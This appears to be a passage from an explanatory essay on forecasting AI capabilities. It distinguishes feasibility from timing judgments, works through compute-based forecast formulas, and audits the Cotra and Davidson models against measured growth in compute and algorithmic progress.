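# Whether and When: Feasibility Judgments and Timing Judgments in AI Capability Forecasts

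## What a forecast of an AI capability asserts

A forecast of an AI capability is a claim that AI systems will be able to perform some task, usually by a given date. Researchers make such forecasts in surveys, companies make them to investors, and governments use them to plan for changes in work or security. Most forecasts combine two judgments. A feasibility judgment is about whether known methods can produce the capability given enough computing power, regardless of date. A timing judgment is about when the capability will arrive. A common view is that machine learning researchers judge feasibility well but timing badly, because timing depends on investment, hardware supply and company decisions, which researchers have no special knowledge of.

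### Four questions in one sentence

The hypothetical forecast "AI will be able to do the work of a tax accountant by 2030" combines four questions, each with a different kind of answer.

| Question | Name of the answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can known methods and enough compute produce a system that does this work? | Feasibility judgment | The methods, the task, the size of the budget |
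| From when could a well-resourced laboratory build it, if it chose to? | Feasibility date | All of that, plus the price and supply of chips and the pace of research |
| When will such a system actually exist? | Arrival date | All of that, plus some laboratory's decision to build it |
| When will firms and taxpayers use it widely? | Adoption | All of that, plus price, law, liability and habit |

A system cannot exist before somebody could have built it, so the feasibility date is the earliest possible arrival date, and adoption comes later still. This order does not determine how far apart the dates are. If no laboratory is interested in tax, the feasibility date may pass without any observable sign.

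"The work of a tax accountant" also needs a definition. A model might score well on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) made from old accountancy exams and still fail at the parts of the job that involve missing receipts and evasive clients. Two people may disagree about the forecast only because they define the job differently.

Suppose two imaginary researchers, Mara and Jonas, are forecasting when an AI system will do the same job. Both judge that the methods of 2026 would suffice, given a hundred times the compute of the largest training run so far. Mara expects investment and chip production to keep growing, so that some laboratory has the hardware by 2029, wants the product, and finishes it in 2030. Jonas expects a slump in investment to hold back new data centers for more than a decade, after which laboratories spend their scarce chips on software and drug design,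 where customers pay more. He expects the system to arrive in 2052. They agree on feasibility but differ by 22 years on arrival, and no machine learning experiment would narrow that gap, because they disagree about investment and how laboratories will use their chips. Forecasters can also agree on a date but disagree on feasibility. A colleague, Lena, might believe that known methods will never do the job but still share Mara's date of 2030, because she expects somebody to invent better methods in time.

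Forecasters who appear to disagree are often predicting different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. They observe that AI researchers typically forecast existence, while economists forecast economic effects. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that match people at most economically valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right. Past technologies are a mixed guide to how long the gap lasts. Electrification raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

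### Compute, methods and progress in methods

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and compare amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Much of today's AI rests on a simple use of compute, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes as training a predictor on a very large body of data and then harnessing the result with a variety of other techniques. The predictor's remaining error is called its pretraining loss. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in this stage, among other things (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

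Scaling laws give researchers some technical basis for feasibility judgments. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its error, from its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. A forecaster can use it to estimate the loss from a training run a hundred times larger, but must judge separately whether a model with that loss can handle a tax audit.

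Known methods are techniques that researchers have published or used by the time of the judgment, along with ordinary refinements of them. The compute requirement of a capability is the compute a laboratory would need to reach it with the methods of a given year. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers this requirement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures it as a ratio. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new method reaches the same level with C/f, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of f. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain since some base year. The paper cites an earlier estimate that training methods for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a little over four orders of magnitude, while physical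 compute grew by seven orders of magnitude. On those figures, effective compute grew by more than eleven orders of magnitude in about a decade.

The size of such gains is hard to estimate. In one example from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That difference doesn't measure a month's progress, since the two companies had presumably been using different methods for some time. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), estimates of how much the compute requirement falls each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Over four years, the requirement for an AI tax accountant would fall by a factor of 81 at the low rate and about 13 million at the high rate.

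### How far "known" and "enough" stretch

Both conditions in a feasibility judgment are elastic, and a generous reading of either can rescue almost any positive answer.

The "known methods" for training a modern model are a bundle of techniques that keeps changing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 separate innovations in the pretraining of just two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. It is unclear when such changes add up to a new method. To find out which changes had mattered, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, swapped out one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a fixed error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The large gains came from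 replacing the LSTM, an older network type, with the Transformer, and from correcting the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. Of a reconstructed gain of 3,360 times by 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer and 3.7 to the corrected rule, together 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Their runs used very small models, so these factors are extrapolations.

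The Transformer was an invention by any reasonable standard. The corrected rule added no new component and would pass for ordinary refinement, yet on these estimates it produced a larger gain than any of the component changes in the experiment. The size of a gain is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody has gone beyond known methods. Reinforcement learning is a more recent example of the same problem. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Although the technique was decades old, a researcher who had considered only what larger pretraining runs would achieve would have missed the improvement. Whether that researcher was right about "known methods" depends on how strictly one reads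 the phrase.

A judgment about known methods also becomes outdated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A loss curve alone doesn't show how much of this speedup comes from better methods rather than more compute, but if methods account for much of it, a list of known methods from 2025 is already badly out of date.

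"Enough compute" has a worse problem. Without an upper limit, it makes nearly every capability feasible by definition, so the judgment provides no information about AI. For example, exhaustive search is a known method that generates every possible program up to some length and tests each one against a large set of past tax cases. With unlimited compute, the search succeeds if any of those programs can pass the test. In practice there are far too many programs to test, since there are about 10^301 different programs of just 1,000 bits and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

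Some limit is therefore necessary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) ties "feasible" in its surveys to what one of the best-resourced laboratories could do in under a year. That rules out absurd budgets, but it makes feasibility depend on the date, since what a laboratory can afford changes every year. Another option is to grade feasibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a mechanism's feasibility as high if "the world basically knows how to do this", and as medium if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. The cleanest option is to name an amount, such as 10^28 FLOP with the methods of 2026, which gives people a definite claim to disagree about.

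The two conditions are not independent, even when a forecast names an amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times at a loose error threshold to 29 times at a stricter one, so the value of a method depends on how much compute is used with it. A laboratory can also use compute to look for new methods. Barnett estimates that half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on as few as eight high-end chips, but the compute used for the more demanding ones has doubled every year.

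### Drexler's distinction

The idea that one can foresee what is possible without foreseeing when owes much to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who applied it to nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he argued that people would one day build machines that assemble objects atom by atom, and pointed to living cells, where ribosomes already build complex molecules from instructions. He also argued that engineers might foresee more than scientists expect. Biochemists of the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but an engineer has the easier task of designing proteins that fold predictably. If that is right, a feasibility judgment needs only one workable route, while a date depends on which route people take and how hard they pursue it.

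A later book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit separates feasibility from timing more sharply. One chapter, published by the Foresight Institute as *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, calls the behavior of molecular machines "a matter for calculation" but says that technology timetables "can't be calculated from the laws of nature", since dates depend on what people do with their time and resources. The chapter says that funders, such as corporate executives and government science agencies, greatly influence the direction of research, and that researchers, who tend to work on what they find interesting and think possible, play a central role. Drexler came to call the approach of calculating what is physically possible exploratory engineering, the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*. The model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky,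 who published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903 but could not have calculated from his equations that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, was less confident on this point in his foreword to *Engines of Creation*. He thought it virtually impossible to predict in detail which alternatives would become technically feasible more than about half a century ahead, because anyone who could see that clearly could probably build them much sooner. This objection applies most to detailed predictions. It still allows the broad claim that some route exists, but broad claims are also the hardest to check.

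### Three claims and what would count against them

Applied to AI, the common view is that researchers are reliable on feasibility but unreliable on timing, and that they are unreliable on timing because they know too little about money, hardware and organizations. Grace and colleagues write more cautiously that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and "might thus lack generic forecasting skills, or expertise in non-technical factors". The common view omits the first of these possible weaknesses. Grace and colleagues also credit researchers only with being well placed to make educated guesses.

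The claim that researchers are unreliable on timing is the easiest of these to test, because the predicted dates eventually arrive. Good calibration would count against it, meaning that about half of the events to which researchers gave a 50 percent chance by some year had happened by then. A clear advantage over laypeople or over a simple extrapolation of trends would also count against it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming" and cites an analysis of 95 predictions in which experts contradicted one another and did not do distinguishably better than non-experts. A fair test must also separate the date a system becomes feasible from the date it is built. A researcher who correctly predicts that a system will be feasible in 2027 will look wrong in 2035 if no laboratory has chosen to build it.

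The claim about causes needs a different kind of evidence, since researchers could misjudge dates for purely technical reasons, such as getting the compute requirement wrong or failing to anticipate an invention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both technical limits and energy bottlenecks among the things that could slow progress, and only energy bottlenecks are clearly outside a researcher's field. The claim would lose support if researchers erred just as badly on questions that don't depend on money, such as the result of an experiment with a fixed budget. It would also lose support if people who know the chip industry and the capital markets were no better at predicting when capabilities would arrive. If training in probability removed most of the error, the main cause would be poor forecasting skill.

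It is hard to test how reliable experts are when they judge feasibility. Disagreement limits how reliable they can be as a group, because if 60 percent of researchers say that known methods can produce some capability and 40 percent say that they cannot, at least 40 percent are wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that experts do disagree in this way about whether current approaches can reach general intelligence. Negative claims are also easier to refute than positive ones. One working system refutes the claim that known methods cannot do a tax accountant's work, but no number of failures refutes the claim that they can, if it has no date or budget, because its defender can always ask for more compute or refinement. A tally of past positive claims will therefore contain successes, pending cases and hardly any errors. Useful evidence has to come from claims that something was impossible, or from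 positive claims that named a budget which somebody then spent.

A claim that a technology is feasible can remain unsettled for decades, as with Drexler's assemblers. In 2006, twenty years after *Engines of Creation*, a committee of the US National Academies reported in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* that their feasibility was difficult to evaluate because many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in experiments. It concluded that the capabilities such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A commenter in the forum discussion *How and why to read Drexler on AI* credits Drexler with foreseeing a global hypertext system within a decade. But his main timing prediction failed. According to the blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), he predicted assemblers within 30 years of 1986. The post blames governments that could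 no longer run anything like the Manhattan Project, and investors put off by long horizons and uncertain profits. That explanation may well be correct, but funding would have been just as scarce if assemblers were physically impossible, so the lack of funding doesn't show that Drexler was right about feasibility.

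## How a compute requirement becomes a date

When a feasibility judgment includes a compute requirement, a forecaster can turn it into a date by estimating when a laboratory will be able to afford that much compute. The best-known long-range AI forecasts since 2020 have worked this way. Forecasters now have several years of data on the inputs and can see where these forecasts went wrong.

### The formula

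The conversion starts from the amount of compute a capability would require using the methods of a base year. Nobody knows this amount exactly, so the forecaster spreads probability over many orders of magnitude. F(x) is the probability that 10^x FLOP would be enough, assuming that some amount would. The probability that no amount would be enough with known methods is q. Here "no amount" has to mean no amount that anyone could conceivably assemble, because exhaustive search would succeed at almost anything with unlimited compute.

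The forecaster then estimates E(t), the effective compute of the largest training run that a well-resourced laboratory could carry out in year t:

E(t) = spending × FLOP per dollar × change in run length × algorithmic gain

Spending is the value of the hardware that the laboratory devotes to the run. FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve, and a longer run gets more calculation out of the same chips. These three factors together give physical compute. The algorithmic gain starts at 1 in the base year. The capability becomes feasible when E(t) reaches the requirement, so:

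P(feasible by t) = (1 − q) × F(log E(t))

The logarithm is base 10, so it counts orders of magnitude. F, q and the algorithmic gain are machine learning questions, while spending and run length depend on company decisions, and FLOP per dollar depends on the chip industry. If researchers get dates wrong because they know too little about money and hardware, the errors in forecasts of this kind should come mainly from their assumptions about spending and chips.

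### Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster estimated that training an AI tax accountant with that year's methods would take 10^35 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10^23, or 12 orders of magnitude less. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years, around 2042. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.029 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in 11.7 years, around 2032.

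If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by 3.6 years at the slower growth rate and by 1.9 years at the faster one. Faster growth therefore reduces the effect of errors about the requirement. Errors about the growth rate can move the date much further, especially when the gap between current compute and the requirement is wide. A forecaster who assumes 3.6-fold growth when the true rate is 10.7-fold is wrong by 9.9 years. At the slower rate, the requirement would have to be off by a factor of more than 300,000 to move the date as far.

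To apply the whole formula, let F be a bell curve centered on 35 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 3, and let q be 20 percent.

| Year | P(feasible) at 3.6× a year | P(feasible) at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 23% |
| 2035 | 9% | 70% |
| 2040 | 31% | 80% |
| 2050 | 75% | 80% |

With fast growth, the probability reaches 80 percent by 2040 and stays there. By then a laboratory could afford enough compute to meet almost any requirement in the forecaster's range, and the only remaining doubt is whether known methods can produce the capability at all. A forecaster who sets q above 50 percent never gets a median date, however fast compute grows.

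The table also shows the danger of treating growth as known. A forecaster certain of 3.6-fold growth gives feasibility by 2030 a 1 percent chance, but one who thinks the two growth rates are equally likely gives it 12 percent.

All this assumes that growth continues. If it fell to 1.5-fold a year, an error of two orders of magnitude in the requirement would shift the date by more than 11 years. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some companies are expanding faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But the largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by taking a rising share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely.

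### New methods and decisions to build

The formula gives the date on which known methods become affordable. Somebody may invent a better method first. If N(t) is the chance of such an invention by year t, and the two events are independent, the chance that at least one has happened by then is 1 − (1 − P)(1 − N). In the slow-growth column, a 10 percent chance of a new method by 2040 would raise the probability for that year from 31 to 38 percent.

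The routes overlap because the algorithmic gain already includes some inventions. Forecasters estimate this gain from past trends, and the Transformer accounts for much of the trend. Forecasters who extend it are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that inventions of similar value will keep coming.

The formula also covers only feasibility. To predict an arrival date, a forecaster has to estimate whether a laboratory will choose to build the system and how long that will take. In practice, feasibility and timing are hard to separate because the available data show what laboratories spent on training runs, which may be far less than they could have spent.

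### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was the most influential forecast of this type. It forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, which commentators usually treat as roughly the same as artificial general intelligence. The model had four main inputs: the compute required with 2020 methods, algorithmic progress, the price of compute, and spending.

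For the requirement, Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. One group started from the amount of calculation in a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. A much higher guess counted all the calculation in animal brains over evolution. The median requirement was about 10^35 FLOP, and with her growth assumptions, the median date fell in the early 2050s. The 3.6-fold annual growth that later commentators quote for her model can be only a rough summary of it, because constant growth at that rate from GPT-3 would have reached 10^35 FLOP about a decade earlier.

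The requirement depended surprisingly little on machine learning. Part of the estimate was a judgment that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one order. This judgment drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. That is a serious problem because the estimate is supposed to describe the methods of a particular year. If methods improve threefold a year, the requirement falls by 9.5 orders of magnitude in 20 years, so an estimate that stays the same can be right for at most one point in that period.

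Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress also relied on little evidence. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and the trend corresponded to the requirement halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the requirement halving every 32 months. She reasoned that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has yet trained, and that such a system might need advances on several separate problems at once.

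### Davidson's feedback loops

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that kept Cotra's basic approach but let AI speed up its own development. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he also estimated how much more effective compute separates an AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, from one that could do all of them. His estimates ranged from 1 to 9 orders of magnitude, with the most weight around 4.

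Two feedback loops shorten the time needed to cross that gap. In the first, impressive systems attract investors. Spending in the model grows much faster after a "wake-up" date, which Davidson guessed would be about 2034. In the second, AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. The model limits this effect with a standard economic formula for substituting capital for labor, in which tasks that AI can't yet do slow progress on the rest. With these loops, the growth of E(t) depends on its current level.

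The loops make a large difference late in the process. At a constant growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, 4 orders of magnitude would take 10 years, but in Davidson's central scenario the move from 20 to 100 percent of jobs takes about three. Davidson ran the model many times, drawing each of its 16 main parameters and roughly 50 lesser ones at random from a range of values. The median date for human-level AI was 2043. Changing the compute requirement easily shifted that date, but the acceleration near the end remained under most changes to the settings.

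### Which inputs were wrong

By early 2026, the dates in both forecasts looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared their inputs with data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, so they had roughly foreseen the boom in data centers. They had ignored changes in the length of training runs. They had also greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming about 30 percent a year when the measured rate was 200 percent. Overall, they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

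Epoch estimates that physical compute alone has grown by a factor of 3.6, the same factor Cotra and Davidson expected from physical compute and better methods together. Dividing their total by an algorithmic gain of 1.3 implies that they expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold. Correcting one input at a time, for the same gap of 12 orders of magnitude, shows how much each error shifted the forecast date.

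| Physical compute, growth a year | Algorithmic gain a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (forecast) | 1.3× (forecast) | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 1.3× (forecast) | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| 2.8× (forecast) | 3.0× (measured) | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 3.0× (measured) | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting the algorithmic gain alone removes 8.5 years, and correcting physical compute alone removes 3.7. On these figures, the largest error was in the algorithmic gain, a technical input. If the main problem were ignorance of money and chips, one would expect the largest error to be in physical compute.

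Cotra's downward adjustment explains only part of the gap, because even the unadjusted 1.7-fold rate from the image classifiers is well short of threefold. Alexander argues that algorithmic progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than on hard ones, and that matching AlexNet was easy. If so, progress at the frontier was faster than the classifier rate, and Cotra, who suspected it was slower, adjusted in the wrong direction.

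According to Alexander, the very high and very low guesses about the compute requirement in Cotra's model roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-based guess with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He admits that this may have been luck.

### A second audit gives a less tidy answer

Alexander took many of his numbers from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. Crox raised growth in effective compute to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch's estimates of a four- to fivefold increase in physical compute and a threefold algorithmic gain. He also lowered the compute requirement for full automation of the economy from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 methods.

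| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

When Crox changes only the growth rates in Davidson's model to the measured ones, it gives late 2034, not the 2030 that Alexander reports. Crox attributes about half of the total change to the growth rates. His final central range of 2027 to 2028, with a mean of 2030, also depends on the lower compute requirement. So a single bad parameter explains the error in Cotra's model much better than the error in Davidson's.

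The lower requirement is also the less well supported of the two changes. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research and development, and that they represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. He then used Davidson's estimate of the gap between slight and full automation to calculate how much more compute full automation would need. The 2.5 percent figure is a rough judgment within a range of 1 to 10 percent, and Crox concedes that it is hard to ground in data.

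His results also show that fast growth only partly reduces how far an error in the requirement shifts the date. Lowering the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude moves the date by 8 years with the old growth rates and by about 6 with the new ones. If growth stayed constant at 12-fold a year, the date would move by only 3.4 years. A likely reason for the difference is that the model limits growth. For instance, training can use at most 10 percent of the world's AI chips, and with the original settings this cuts the growth of physical compute to about 25 percent a year after 2029.

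The two audits also start from different baselines. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, whereas Crox says Davidson's model starts at about 2.5-fold. Crox's figure comes from the default settings of the model's interactive version. In those settings, the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, the share of it spent on chips by 19 percent, and the fraction of chips used for training by about 55 percent, which together make 1.9-fold growth. Software adds roughly 1.25-fold, for a total close to 2.5. This product excludes improvements in the chips themselves, because the model calculates them separately. Alexander's comparison includes a separate yearly multiplier for FLOP per dollar, and a value between 1.4 and 1.5 would account for the difference. Comparing Crox's old rate with Alexander's new one would therefore overstate the error.

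How much of the shortfall in growth came from algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. With Alexander's figures, the algorithmic gain accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. With Crox's, it accounts for only about half, and the rest comes from physical compute, mostly because companies devoted more chips to training than Davidson had assumed. Both audits show a serious error in the forecast of algorithmic progress, but only Alexander's supports the claim that the forecasters got the economics right.

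### What the error shows about expertise

Cotra warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input. Her error is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine learning specialist would have done after serious study. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research later guessed, correctly, that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

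Hobbhahn also criticized the model more generally for treating the algorithmic gain and the price of compute as single values instead of ranges. As the 2030 row of the first table suggests, false certainty about growth can make an early date look almost impossible. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026. A blogger writing as Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model really depended on one or two parameters. But he focused mainly on the wrong one, the assumption that chips would keep improving, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

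Another critic, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole method. He expected some new kind of AI to make the compute calculations irrelevant, and he argued that if known methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Alexander thinks that no such shift had occurred by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders count the reasoning models of 2024, which use more compute on each answer, as the kind of change he expected. The forecasting record can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as a new kind of AI and what counts as ordinary refinement.

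### How fast do methods improve?

Both audits assume that the true algorithmic gain is threefold a year, but that figure is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, and with updated data its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. In a 2026 review of the field for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses that the gain is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

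Researchers have mostly used two methods. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model that relates compute, date and performance across many systems. Both lack data, since companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Both also largely leave out training after pretraining, which has become much more important.

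Similar estimates of algorithmic progress don't confirm one another if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributed a threefold gain a year to better algorithms. The date when a new capability becomes feasible depends on the cost of training, which this estimate doesn't measure.

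Some training estimates measure how quickly later developers can match a capability that somebody has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives one such estimate, equivalent to halving the compute requirement every two months. Later developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, for 3 percent of its training compute. The first developer to reach a capability has no existing system to copy, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the compute requirement falls for a new capability.

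Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models and found that better methods did much more to reduce the compute needed for old capabilities than to reach new ones. Progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between their first period, centered on early 2023, and their last, centered on late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year. For a low score that models had already passed by January 2023, the compute of the smallest sufficient model from a major developer fell 50-fold. But the compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, which was enough on its own to explain the whole improvement in the best score.

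The estimates lead to very different dates. The table below applies each to the same gap of 12 orders of magnitude, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstructed for 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 13.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | about 3.5× | 10.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, two model families | 4× to 5× | 9.6 to 10.4 |
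| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 7.7 |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 5.1 |

If the highest rate had held since 2020, a laboratory could have afforded Cotra's median requirement in 2025. No system that could do all human work appeared that year. The rate could be too high for new capabilities, the requirement could be too low, or known methods could be insufficient, and a forecaster can't determine which from the date alone. A forecast may also be correct because two errors cancel.

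### When better methods depend on more compute

The formula multiplies physical compute by an algorithmic gain, which assumes that each can change independently of the other. Gundlach and colleagues undermine this assumption by finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A laboratory that only trains a larger Transformer will therefore appear to have improved its algorithms. In one illustration, the gain measured against the LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year without any new algorithms, while the gain for the same models measured against an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

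Some of the "algorithmic progress" that Cotra missed may therefore have resulted from the spending that she predicted well. This weakens the contrast between her wrong technical forecast and her accurate economic one. It also means that if investment slows, the measured gain from better methods would slow too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this link with a review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and test.

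Increases in scale can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress, by an amount that depends on how progress is measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about threefold. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a 2026-style model with only the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that year-to-year comparisons probably exaggerate progress only slightly, but that a comparison with a ten-year-old method could exaggerate it greatly.

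Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain. Ho thinks better training data is another major cause. If methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that the modest differences in the models' design could explain so much. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it for particular tasks.

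Progress may also come in bursts. The sevenfold speedup that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for OpenAI's pretraining loss began abruptly around February 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the research accumulated in that time all at once. If that is right, the jump reflects a delay at one company as well as the pace of discovery, and extrapolating the new slope would be a mistake.

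### A correction without a result

The corrected models are still unconfirmed because the AI they forecast has not yet arrived. Alexander notes that Crox's result of 2030 matches current opinion, but Davidson's 2043 matched the opinion of 2023 just as well. In his earlier summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had worried about this kind of agreement, because the author of a model with many parameters can keep reconsidering any value that produces an odd date until the answer looks sensible.

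Informed forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This means a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One member of the team had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The team changed its view because of an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic, the kind of feedback that Davidson had added to Cotra's model. The system's arrival in 2027 would support a short timeline, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the compute requirement or the growth rate was right.

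## What retrospective studies of other technologies found

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI that can do all human work, but thousands of older technology forecasts have reached their predicted dates, and several research teams have checked them. Their results are the most direct general evidence on whether experts judge feasibility better than timing.

### Experts on "if", trends on "when"

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) concluded in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that collecting specialists' opinions is better for predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods, which extend measured trends such as falling costs, are better for predicting when. This is almost exactly the common view. The expert forecasts included the most events that eventually happened, but the quantitative ones were more accurate overall. Of nine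 attributes tested, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

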